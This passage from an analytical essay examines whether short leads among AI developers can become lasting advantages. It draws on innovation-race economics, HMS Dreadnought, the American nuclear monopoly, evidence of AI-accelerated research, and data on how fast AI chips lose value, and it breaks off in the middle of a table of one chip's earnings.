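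In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the same two economists added uncertainty about how quickly research would succeed. In their model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. Leads in AI are short and gaps are often small, so this result seems to favour the second view.

*A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004) models two companies that keep innovating with no finishing line, which is closer to the situation of AI developers than a race with a fixed end. In the model, a company invests when it is far enough ahead to make its lead durable, and also when it is behind and wants to avoid falling hopelessly far back. Competition is therefore not generally fiercest when the two companies are closest.

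*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) studies what happens when followers can copy. In the model, each industry has two companies, and a follower must draw level before it can take the lead. A company's incentive to innovate is the difference between its profit if it succeeds and its profit if it doesn't. Tied companies that compete hard on price earn very little, so they have a lot to gain from getting ahead.

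In their model, h is the yearly rate at which followers catch up by imitation, without doing any research. When each innovation is small and the rivals' products are not identical, a leading or tied company's effort is proportional to 1/(β(r + h)), where β sets the cost of research. This has the same form as m/(c(r + d)) in the invented example, with imitation (h) in place of decay (d). Easier imitation makes each company try less in any given position, as the first view predicts.

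But easier copying also produces more ties. When two companies are tied, both try to move the frontier forward; otherwise only the leader does. In much of the model, tied companies also try harder than leaders do.

The simplest version of the model shows how these effects combine. A company can be at most one step ahead, so the leader does no research and waits for the follower to catch up. Suppose the leader earns 1 a year, tied companies earn 0.25 each and the follower earns nothing, with β = 1 and r = 0.1. These values are invented, but the results follow from Aghion and colleagues' equations.

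| Ease of copying, h | Effort of each tied company | Share of time tied | Advances of the frontier per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13 | 21% | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 36% | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 53% | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 76% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 95% | 0.27 |

A tied company's effort falls in each successive row of the table. Yet the frontier advances faster as h rises to about 1, because the companies spend more time level with each other. Beyond that, copying is so easy that neither company has much reason to innovate. Aghion and colleagues also find, for most settings of the full model, that a little imitation speeds up progress and a lot slows it down.

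Short leads could therefore discourage every developer while speeding up the race as a whole. It's hard to tell which side of the peak AI is on because nobody has measured h for AI developers, and it would be difficult to separate copying from independent research.

AI also differs from the model because it has more than two leading developers and because they often overtake each other without being level first. The overtaking may not matter much, since Aghion and colleagues say their main results would hold if a follower that caught up also gained a small lead.

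Some experimental evidence supports the claim that ties make companies try harder. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014), pairs of people acted as companies. In each round, one of the two could pay to raise their chance of moving up a step. The player who was ahead received the full profit, and the one behind received nothing. Depending on the session, tied players shared all of the leader's profit, half of it or none.

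Tied players invested significantly more when a tie paid less. Players who were behind invested less, since catching up was worth less, and the drop was larger when the game was likely to end soon. Overall, tougher competition led to more innovation. In a laboratory experiment, Kassab and Xie (2025, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*) also found that average effort was highest among tied players.

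Data from real industries are more mixed. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) found that innovation first rises with competition and then falls. They explain this by the same two effects: competition spurs companies that are level with their rivals and discourages those that are behind.

These findings make the second view more plausible for developers that are close together, and less so for those that have already fallen behind. But the 2014 experiment varied how much a tie paid, not how fast a lead faded, so it is good evidence that people work hard to escape a tie but only indirect evidence about obsolescence.

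### HMS Dreadnought

The best-known historical case is the British battleship HMS Dreadnought. Britain already had the world's largest navy when it began building the ship in October 1905. Dreadnought entered service in December 1906 with ten 12-inch guns, while most earlier battleships had four heavy guns and a mixture of smaller ones. Steam turbines gave it a speed of 21 knots, about three knots more than the ships it replaced.

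The Dreadnought made every older battleship second-rate, and Britain owned more of them than anyone else. These ships lost value through obsolescence rather than wear, since they could still fight as well as before. Britain led Germany by one ship of the new type. Germany began building its own dreadnoughts in 1907. In 1909, after a public scare about the pace of German construction, Britain decided to build eight more. Newer designs outclassed the original Dreadnought within five years.

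The change also drew in countries that could never have matched the old fleets. Brazil had approved a large naval programme in 1904, but after seeing the new ship it switched the money to dreadnoughts. Argentina and Chile then ordered their own.

HMS Dreadnought seems to fit the second view very well. Britain had the biggest naval lead, made that lead obsolete by building the ship, and then had to keep building to stay ahead. But historians disagree about whether Britain gave up anything it could have kept. Critics at the time said it had thrown away its advantage and let Germany start again on nearly equal terms. Defenders usually reply that another country would soon have built a similar ship. The Italian engineer Vittorio Cuniberti had published the idea in 1903, and the United States and Japan were both working on similar designs. If the defenders are right, Britain could only choose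 who would make its fleet obsolete, and it at least gained time by going first.

Historians also disagree about the motive. Arthur Marder, whose account was the standard one for decades, treated the growing German navy as the main concern of British policy. Jon Sumida and Nicholas Lambert later gave more weight to the cost of the British navy and to Britain's older rivalry with France and Russia. They also stressed that Admiral John Fisher, who pushed the Dreadnought through, was more interested in fast battlecruisers. Matthew Seligmann has since argued that Germany did worry the British navy from early on. If saving money was the main motive, the Dreadnought is weaker evidence that fear of a rival drives this kind of innovation, though the race that followed would still show how hard it was to stop racing.

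The race also came to an end. From about 1912 Germany gave priority to its army, and Britain still had clearly more dreadnoughts when war began in 1914. Germany stopped trying to close the gap when the cost became too high, much like the developer in the threshold example. Individual ships went out of date in a few years, but Britain had the money and shipyards to keep replacing them.

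## The view that a short lead can be turned into a lasting one

People who hold this view can agree that leads in AI last only months, but they think the leader can use that time to gain a longer-lasting advantage, such as a faster research programme, a bigger stock of chips or military superiority. This works only if the leader gains that advantage before its rivals catch up.

In the first view's formula, this means a large value for A, the advantage that outlasts the lead. The hypothetical developer in that example paid $400 million for a four-month lead, for a net loss of $200 million. Suppose it also had a 10% chance of turning the lead into a position worth $10 billion. That chance is worth $1 billion on average, so the developer would now gain an average of $800 million by hurrying.

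This is the strongest case for racing despite short leads, but the same arithmetic would justify racing for almost any prize if someone imagines it large enough. Supporters of the view therefore need to identify a mechanism that could plausibly deliver the prize. They have proposed several, and each works only under certain conditions.

### AI that does AI research

A developer's models can write its code, run its experiments and help choose what to try next. Better models then arrive sooner and speed up the research further.

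Anthropic seems to be counting on this. It filed the prospectus for its share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the core business plan is "closing the loop", which means having AI improve AI. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. That is good evidence of what Anthropic believes, but it supports the second view at least as much as the third, because a company that fears losing to automated rivals must expect those rivals to automate too.

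Faster research doesn't by itself lengthen a lead if followers later get the same speedup. Suppose a follower is four months behind on the same path, and each developer's speed depends only on how good its AI is. The leader speeds up first, but four months later the follower has equally good AI and speeds up by the same amount, so it stays four months behind however fast both are going.

When AI progress speeds up, a lead of the same length becomes a larger capability gap. A four-month lead is a little under 5 ECI points at the recent pace. At ten times that pace it would be about 47, more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5.2. A leader that far ahead for four months might be able to do something decisive. Otherwise, its lead will last only if the follower can't take the same path, for instance because the follower has too few chips.

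The loop also has to keep going. Research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, so progress accelerates only if better AI does enough extra research to more than make up for this. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements to training methods help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his made-up example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in one that uses 100,000 times as much computation. Some apparent software progress therefore comes from having more chips, and a developer with a fixed number of chips would improve more slowly than past trends suggest.

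Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress over a few months, and the size of their training runs changes little in that time. He asks them to publish the data that would settle the question. If he is wrong, a leader can't widen its lead through software alone.

Making a short lead last also requires secrecy, because a follower that steals the leader's methods or weights gets the faster research too. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that China could probably steal the recipe for training an AI that outperforms the best human researchers, and perhaps even its weights.

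### The evidence that AI progress is speeding up

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, November 2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This suggests Anthropic thinks its rivals could copy at least part of its advantage.

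The AI Futures Project made this assessment the main basis for its new forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was below 4%.

All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Several simple methods give similar dates for the superhuman researcher. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on how the calculation treats uncertainty,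 and extending staff estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.

These estimates cover how fast one company is moving and when the first superhuman researcher will arrive, so they are little help in judging how long the second would take.

Others have explained Anthropic's acceleration differently. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Anthropic may have adopted large-scale training for reasoning later, in which case it accelerated because it was catching up. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) shows that METR's chart also fits a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Both are forum posts by people who hadn't seen the redacted evidence, but they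 show that the published data fit more than one explanation.

OpenAI's evidence concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports how well its models predict unseen code from OpenAI's own codebase. The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss, and lower is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that produced major results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the correct next piece of text rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model.

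Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the scores of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

That doesn't mean OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from trying tasks. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Conversely, OpenAI's loss broke its trend while two broad indexes of capability, including the ECI, didn't. In a research note from December 2026, METR suggests this happened because models differ in how well they use a longer answer, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s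 perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The cause of the steep fall is also unclear. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that two years of ordinary human research then produced its gains all at once. If so, the slope should flatten again once OpenAI has used up that backlog of gains.

The fall in OpenAI's loss curve also doesn't show that the company is leaving its rivals behind. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a curve for his own company, and it falls too. The two curves are hard to compare because, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), loss depends on the test data and on how a model divides text into pieces. Showing that one developer is pulling away would require measuring both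 on the same scale and finding that the follower takes longer and longer to match the leader. Both companies could speed up and still stay the same number of months apart.

### User data

The second route is the loop that Gavin Baker described, in which a better model attracts more users, whose data improve the model. Zhang and Zhang include this loop in their model of the AI market. In that model, a market of equal competitors becomes unstable if developers learn from data quickly enough compared with how fast the data go out of date. One developer then ends up with nearly the whole market, even without predatory pricing or barriers to entry.

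A simplified version, which keeps only their equation for market share, shows how such a threshold works. Let a be the share of a model's capability that comes from user data. A developer with 1% more data than a rival then has a × 1% more capability. Customers respond to capability with strength θ, so at equal prices it has θa × 1% more customers, and new data arrive in proportion to customers. If old data go out of date at a yearly rate δ, and r is the logarithm of the ratio between the two stocks of data, then near equality

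dr/dt = δ(θa − 1)r

The lead in data grows if θa is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. With Zhang and Zhang's value of 2.5 for θ, user data would have to provide more than 40% of a model's capability for the lead to grow. When data go out of date faster, each developer has less useful data at any time, which lowers a and makes it harder to reach the threshold.

Even above the threshold, the leader might not pull away quickly. If user data provided 60% of capability and went out of date at a rate of 0.5 a year, a small lead would take 2.8 years to double. A rival's new training method could easily reverse the lead before then.

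Besides user data, developers train on existing text, data that models generate, and problems whose answers a computer can check, none of which requires users. Anthropic reached first place on Epoch AI's index without a consumer product as widely used as ChatGPT. Perhaps user data matter less than Baker thinks, or data from Anthropic's business customers are more useful per user.

### Profits reinvested in chips

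A leader can also spend what it earns on computing power, which would turn an advantage that loses value in months into one that lasts years. This works only if the leader earns enough for its spending to make a difference and its rivals can't match that spending with outside funding.

Anthropic's finances suggest that the first condition is becoming more realistic. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, more than three times its total for 2025, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). Computing and infrastructure cost the company 160% of its revenue in 2025 but only 48% in the first half of 2026. It made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter.

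However, Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it now earns. Huxiu counts over $530 billion in computing commitments over the next eight to ten years, and Mowshowitz puts the total for all of them at roughly $800 billion. Spread evenly, the lower figure is about $60 billion a year. To keep computing at 48% of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of about $125 billion a year, nearly twice its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

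Investors are still paying for much of the expansion. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand when it filed. A lead in the model market helps a developer raise money, but investors can also back a follower, and large companies such as Google can pay for AI out of profits from other businesses. The case for a lasting lead is stronger between countries, because export controls can prevent a follower from buying the best chips at any price.

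### Decisive economic advantage

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) treats these routes as versions of a general problem, which is when an early lead in AGI would fade and when it would become a lasting limit on a rival's ability to compete. The report defines a decisive economic advantage as one in which the gap between leader and follower keeps widening and the follower becomes less and less able to challenge the leader. No single score marks the point at which this happens, since a small gap might qualify if it is growing and a large one doesn't if it is closing.

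The report models a leader and a follower whose economies and AI capabilities affect each other. Two kinds of force pull in opposite directions:

- **Forces that close the gap.** The follower learns from technology that spreads, and the leader can't expand instantly because it takes time and money to turn profits into new capacity.
- **Forces that widen it.** Deployment generates data from which the leader learns, and its economic gains pay for infrastructure that the follower can't match. AI that improves itself can add to this, but RAND finds that the other two can be enough without it.

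Nobody knows how strong these forces are, so the author ran simulations over a wide range of assumptions. In one group of results, the forces that close the gap were stronger, and the two sides converged. In the other, feedback passed a critical threshold, and even a modest early lead grew into extreme economic dominance.

A much simpler equation than RAND's shows why the outcomes divide so sharply. Let the gap G grow through feedback at a rate f and shrink through imitation and catching up at a rate e:

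dG/dt = (f − e)G

Suppose the gap starts at 5 points and e is 1 a year, so that without feedback it would halve about every eight months.

| Feedback rate f | Gap after two years | Gap after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 13.6 | 37 |

Whether the gap grows depends only on whether f is larger than e, not on the size of the initial lead. This connects the first and third views, because the faster leads fade, the stronger the feedback has to be for the gap to grow.

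RAND also finds that a follower gets much more for its effort if it acts while the gap is small. In the last row of the table, it could hold the gap steady by making up 2.5 points a year at the start, but would have to make up about 18 after four years. The right response depends on the mechanism behind the leader's advantage, and an advantage in data presumably calls for a different response from one in chips.

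We can't determine from the simulations which group the real world belongs to. RAND warns that governments could overreact to a lead that would have faded anyway or ignore one that is about to become permanent.

So far followers have stayed close on public measures. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 on a broad index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, while the best models from OpenAI and Google at the time scored 53. The large American developers are therefore unlikely to have passed the threshold by then, though they may have had stronger unreleased models.

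### A lead of one to two years

Anthropic thinks the United States could hold a lead much longer than a few months. *2028* (May 2026), which the company published, describes two scenarios for competition with China in 2028, by which time Anthropic expects AI to be transforming the world. The United States and its allies have a commanding lead in one scenario, while Chinese developers are at or near the frontier in the other. Anthropic says that if the United States acts now, "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead".

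The argument is that a developer with more chips can run more experiments and so find more ways to improve its training methods. As AI takes over more of the research, that developer can turn its lead in chips into better methods faster, and then into a durable lead in AI. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study that found the United States could have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector with tighter controls.

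To get this lead, Anthropic wants the American government to close loopholes in its export controls, make distillation of American models harder and speed up the adoption of AI in democracies. The first two would work mainly by slowing the follower, which lowers e in the simple equation instead of raising f. The lead might last only as long as the controls do, unless feedback had become strong enough by then to sustain it. Anthropic says there is no finish line after which one side has won for good.

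Jeffrey Ding attacked the paper in ChinAI, objecting first to its deadline. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, and the company's date is now 2028. Ding says people in the field have been predicting AGI in two years for as long as he has worked in it. The later date makes Anthropic's urgency a little less convincing, but the delay is a year or two, and recent evidence of acceleration supports the urgency.

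Ding's objection about how quickly militaries can put AI to use is more serious. Anthropic says a government could deploy a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding traced this to a discussion of weapons development during the war in Ukraine, and thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones there. He found that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI follows that pattern, a two-year lead would end long before it had much effect on military power.

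Ding also doubts that China would win on adoption if its models were nearly as good. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, despite having strong domestic suppliers. He worries that the controls could backfire by pushing China to develop its own advanced chips. This risk matters more the longer AI takes to affect national power.

Ding allows that self-improving AI could be different, but spends little time on it. One reader, an admirer of his book, called this a mistake, and the criticism seems right. Slow adoption across an economy is a good argument against quick economic or military dominance, but a much weaker one against automated research, since an AI company can use a new model on its own projects before anyone else has access to it. Ding's three engineers did have to reorganise their work, but a small team can do that much faster than an army.

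### Military dominance and the nuclear monopoly

The last route is to use a temporary advantage to impose a lasting result, for example by disarming a rival or forcing it to accept terms. This requires the leader to be willing and able to use its new capability this way before the rival catches up, and the rival to have no adequate defence or means of retaliation.

Cyberattacks probably come closest to meeting the first condition, because software needs no factories. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find and combine software flaws on its own. But software developers can use such a model too. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

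The best historical test of this view is the American nuclear monopoly. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union didn't test one until August 1949. That lead lasted about twelve times as long as the four-month gap between the best closed and open-weight AI models, and the weapon was more destructive than any before it. Yet the United States didn't turn the monopoly into lasting control over nuclear weapons or over Soviet behaviour.

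The United States did try diplomacy. In June 1946 it proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but it would have kept its own bombs until the system was working, and the Soviet Union refused. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet support in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The historian David Holloway has argued that the bomb probably made Stalin more careful about using force but also less willing to compromise, because he didn't want to look intimidated.

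Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war while the American nuclear monopoly lasted. The US government never adopted the idea. There were moral and political objections, and the government also had few bombs for most of the period: about 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. It had about 170 by the end of 1949, but by then the monopoly was over. In May 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities wouldn't by itself make the country surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

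The United States therefore spent most of its lead building enough weapons to exploit it. It also overestimated how long the lead would last. In the summer of 1949, the CIA still thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in 1953. Stalin had ordered a crash programme within weeks of Hiroshima, which fits RAND's advice to followers to act early. Spies gave his scientists the American design, which they copied for their first bomb.

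The American nuclear monopoly is a poor test of the other routes to a lasting lead, because an atomic bomb doesn't design better bombs, collect data or earn money. A developer can also copy a finished model onto every suitable chip it has within days, while each bomb needed its own plutonium or uranium. An AI leader might therefore lose much less of its lead to production. But it would face a rival that could retaliate with nuclear weapons, a threat the United States didn't face before 1949.

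## How fast AI chips lose value

A leader that spends its profits on chips gains a lasting advantage only if chips hold their value much longer than models do. By most measures they do, but published estimates of a chip's life range from one year to more than eight, largely because people measure four different things.

| Measure | Approximate rate |
|---|---|
| Physical failure | Under 1% of chips replaced a year in the best data |
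| Cost of buying the same performance new | Halves about every 21 months |
| Rent | Halves about every three to four years |
| Value in the owner's accounts | Falls in equal steps over five or six years |

A six-year-old chip can still work and be profitable to rent out, even when it is far behind the newest chips and worth nothing in its owner's accounts.

### Physical life

The claim that AI chips wear out in one to three years seems to come from one person, described as a senior AI architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Tom's Hardware reported that the architect expected a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI work, to last one or two years in a busy data centre, and three at most. An investor had made the remarks public on social media, and Tom's Hardware couldn't verify the architect's name. Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips*, an analysis from Princeton's Center for Information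 Technology Policy, nevertheless cites the remarks as evidence for a lifespan of one to three years.

Cloud companies have kept chips in service much longer. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) lists when they retired several old Nvidia models. Google shut down its last P100s in September 2026, about ten years after Nvidia introduced the chip. Microsoft retired the V100 after eight years, and both companies retired the K80 after about seven. Hardware failure was not the reason for any of these retirements. Software may set the limit instead, since Nvidia ended support for the V100's generation in its main programming tools after eight years.

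Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, also seem to last. Analysts quoted by Fortune (2025) said the company was running seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full capacity. This doesn't show how many others failed earlier, so replacement records are better evidence.

Some of the best records come from Delta, a computing cluster at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA). *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 448 A100s there over 895 days and 608 H100s, from Nvidia's next generation, over 146 days. According to Zeoli, NCSA physically replaced six cards in that time, or 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s a year. That is four A100s and two H100s, so the difference between the rates could easily be chance. Even at the higher rate, 95% of the chips would still work after six years.

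Delta is an imperfect guide to commercial data centres because its A100s were busy only 51% of the time on average, and its H100s 41%. The study was also too short to show whether chips fail more often as they age. Data from Oak Ridge, another American laboratory, provide some reassurance on both points. It ran 27,756 V100s at more than 80% use for five and a half years, and only 0.4% of them recorded a double-bit error, a serious kind of memory fault.

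People who expect short lives often cite a much higher failure rate, 9% a year. It comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Meta recorded 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days, of which faulty GPUs caused 148 and faults in the GPUs' memory caused 72. Scaling those 220 up to a year gives

220 × (365 / 54) / 16,384 = 9.1%

and all 419 would give 17%. But Meta counted interruptions, not chips that it had to replace. Thousands of chips work in step during a training run, so a fault in one of them can stop the whole job. After most memory faults the chip switches to a spare row of memory, and the job restarts.

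In the Delta data, errors were far more common than replacements. Cui and colleagues counted 8,863 errors in the part of the A100 that manages access to memory, while NCSA replaced only a handful of cards. The errors still put a typical group of chips out of action for nine or ten minutes a day. Cui and colleagues estimate that a large job would need about 5% more chips than it uses to run 99.9% of the time.

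Even if 9% of chips died each year, more than half would survive for six years. The claim that a chip's useful life is one to three years therefore depends on chips becoming uneconomic while they still work.

### Performance per dollar and per watt

Kshirsagar also argues that a three-year-old chip may not be worth using if competitors have much faster ones. Nvidia's GB200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100, runs inference four to five times as fast as the H100.

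But newer chips also cost much more, so performance per dollar rises more slowly than performance. The 21-month half-life from Epoch AI's figures already accounts for the higher prices. It is a long-run average for the cost of new computing power, and individual chip generations can do better or worse.

Electricity use also affects a chip's value. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), a follow-up to Kshirsagar's article, points out that each generation does more work per watt. This gain is again smaller than the gain in speed. According to figures that Goedecke repeats with some caution, a Blackwell B100 does five times the work of an A100 on twice the power, or 2.5 times as much work per watt.

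Both comparisons are with new chips that a buyer may not be able to get. Rental prices show what customers pay for old chips given the choices they have.

### Rent

H100 rental prices are much lower than in 2023, though they rose for much of 2026. The figures below come from different indices, so some of the apparent price changes reflect differences between the indices.

| Date | H100 rent per hour | Kind of price |
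|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | More than $8 | Market rent cited by Zeoli |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | SemiAnalysis spot composite |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | SemiAnalysis spot composite |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts |
| September 14, 2026 | $2.75 | Spot index cited by Zeoli |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Index of actual transactions |
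| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | Median advertised rate |

SemiAnalysis is a research firm that sells data on the chip industry. Its $3.60 figure is mainly for short rentals, while its $1.70 figure is for customers who commit to a year and usually pay less per hour, so the difference doesn't show that rents more than halved in 2025. Even a single index can mix the two kinds of price. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the firm's H100 series combines prices collected from the market with a survey of contracts.

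The last two rows cover the same week. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) takes the lower figure from transactions at neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The higher figure is the middle of 36 advertised prices. Sellers can advertise any price, so the transactions are probably the better guide.

The rise in one-year contract prices is easier to trust because the starting and ending prices come from the same series. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 38% increase in five months, by which time neoclouds had no capacity left to rent on demand for any type of GPU. This surprised people who had expected Blackwell to make older chips worthless. SemiAnalysis quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that once Blackwells shipped in volume "you couldn't even give Hoppers away" (Hopper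 is the H100's generation).

By October 2026 Huang was saying that a GPU lasts at least eight years, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *A GPU már nem amortizálódik, hanem felértékelődik* (2026). He had a commercial interest in both remarks, since the earlier one encouraged customers to buy new chips and the later one reassured those worried about what their chips would be worth. But prices in October supported him. The same article cites data showing that B200s, another Blackwell chip, were reselling for 158% of their original price.

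The shortage may already be easing. Parekh (2026) wrote in the newsletter *AI* on November 30 that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 and that Anthropic was returning rented chips. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also describes a sudden oversupply. It's too early to know whether this will last, but it's a good reason not to treat the rents of early 2026 as normal.

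The A100 has a longer price history. Amazon offered it for $4.10 an hour in 2020, and six years later it rented for between $1.02 and $1.58. Zeoli puts the decline at 18% a year. The low and high prices imply declines of 21% and 15% a year, or half-lives of 3.0 and 4.4 years. The true decline was probably somewhat slower, because large cloud companies like Amazon tend to charge more than the marketplaces where people now rent A100s.

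Prices for longer contracts give some idea of what the market expects next. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) models a GB300 that rents for $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract and about $4.00 an hour on a six-year contract. If the six-year price is the average of the rents people expect over that period, they expect rent to fall by about 22% a year, a half-life of a little under three years. This estimate is rough because it ignores interest and the discount a customer gets for taking on risk, but it is close to what happened to the A100.

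### When an old chip is worth running

Once an owner has paid for a chip, the purchase price no longer matters to the decision to keep it on. The owner should run the chip as long as

rent > power + hosting

where hosting covers space, cooling and upkeep in a data centre. Zeoli estimates these costs for an A100 at about $0.05 an hour for power and $0.36 for hosting. At today's rents the chip earns roughly two and a half to four times what it costs to run. If its rent kept falling by 18% a year, it would reach 40 cents in about five to seven years, when the A100 would be 11 to 13 years old. Nvidia might well end software support before then.

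It makes sense to keep running a chip at rents far too low to justify buying one. In December 2023, SemiAnalysis calculated that a fairly inefficient company borrowing at 13% could run an H100 for $1.525 an hour, most of which was the cost of buying the chip, with hosting a minor part. At the October 2025 low of $1.70 an hour, an owner with those costs was barely making money, but rent could have fallen by another three quarters before it made sense to turn the chip off.

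A fall in rents therefore removes very little computing power. It discourages people from buying new chips, but the old ones keep running for whoever can use them, even if the developer that bought them has dropped out of the race. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* gives the example of xAI, which couldn't use all its capacity and sold some to Anthropic and Google. A developer that falls behind can recover part of what it spent on chips this way, but not what it spent on an outdated model.

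The rule changes when electricity is scarce. Princeton CITP notes that an operator with a fixed supply of power has to consider what else it could do with that power. Suppose two A100s each rent for $1.30 an hour and cost $0.40 an hour to run, so together they make $1.80 an hour. A new chip that uses as much power as both and does five times the work of one could rent for $6.50 an hour and make $5.70 after $0.80 in running costs. If customers rent the chip 70% of the time, the extra $3.90 an hour comes to about $24,000 a year, which would pay for a $50,000 chip in just over two years. The operator should therefore replace the A100s even though they are profitable.

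Operators sometimes retire chips that still work. Goedecke gives the example of the Titan supercomputer, which its operators shut down in favour of its successor, Summit, though it could have kept running. A replaced chip may still be worth something to someone with spare electricity.

The operator also has to be able to buy the new chip. Nishball and colleagues say that the main bottleneck was data centres in 2025 and chip production by early 2026. That fits the rents quite well, because operators with more space and power than chips have no reason to throw out an old one.

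A shortage can raise the rent of an old chip even when much better ones exist. Suppose a new chip does four times the work of an old one and rents for $6. Ignoring any difference in convenience, a customer who can get the new chip will pay at most $1.50 for the old one. If a shortage pushes the new chip's rent to $10, that limit rises to $2.50. Customers who can't get the new chip at all may pay more.

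How long this lasts depends on what uses people find for computing power. MBI Deep Dives argues that rents for older chips would be much lower in 2026 without AI coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex, and doubts that even the companies renting out chips know what demand will be in three to five years. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues more optimistically that open-weight models create demand that doesn't depend on having the newest chips. Ornn sells a price index for computing power, so it benefits from interest in this market, but the argument is plausible.

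### One chip's earnings

Zeoli works out what an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 would earn over six years. He assumes that it costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network, that customers rent it for 6,132 hours a year (70% of the time) and that it costs $0.40 an hour to run. For the first three years he uses the spot rents of the time, and for the rest he assumes $2.35. In each of those later years the chip makes

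(2.35 − 0.40) × 6,132 = $11,957.

The table compares his cash figures with two ways of spreading the $40,000 cost. Straight-line depreciation, which the large cloud companies use, charges the same amount every year. The last column spreads the cost in proportion to his cash figures.

| Year | Cash after running costs | Straight-line charge | Charge as share of cash | Charge in proportion to cash |
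|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,500 | $6,700 | 21% | $12,900 |
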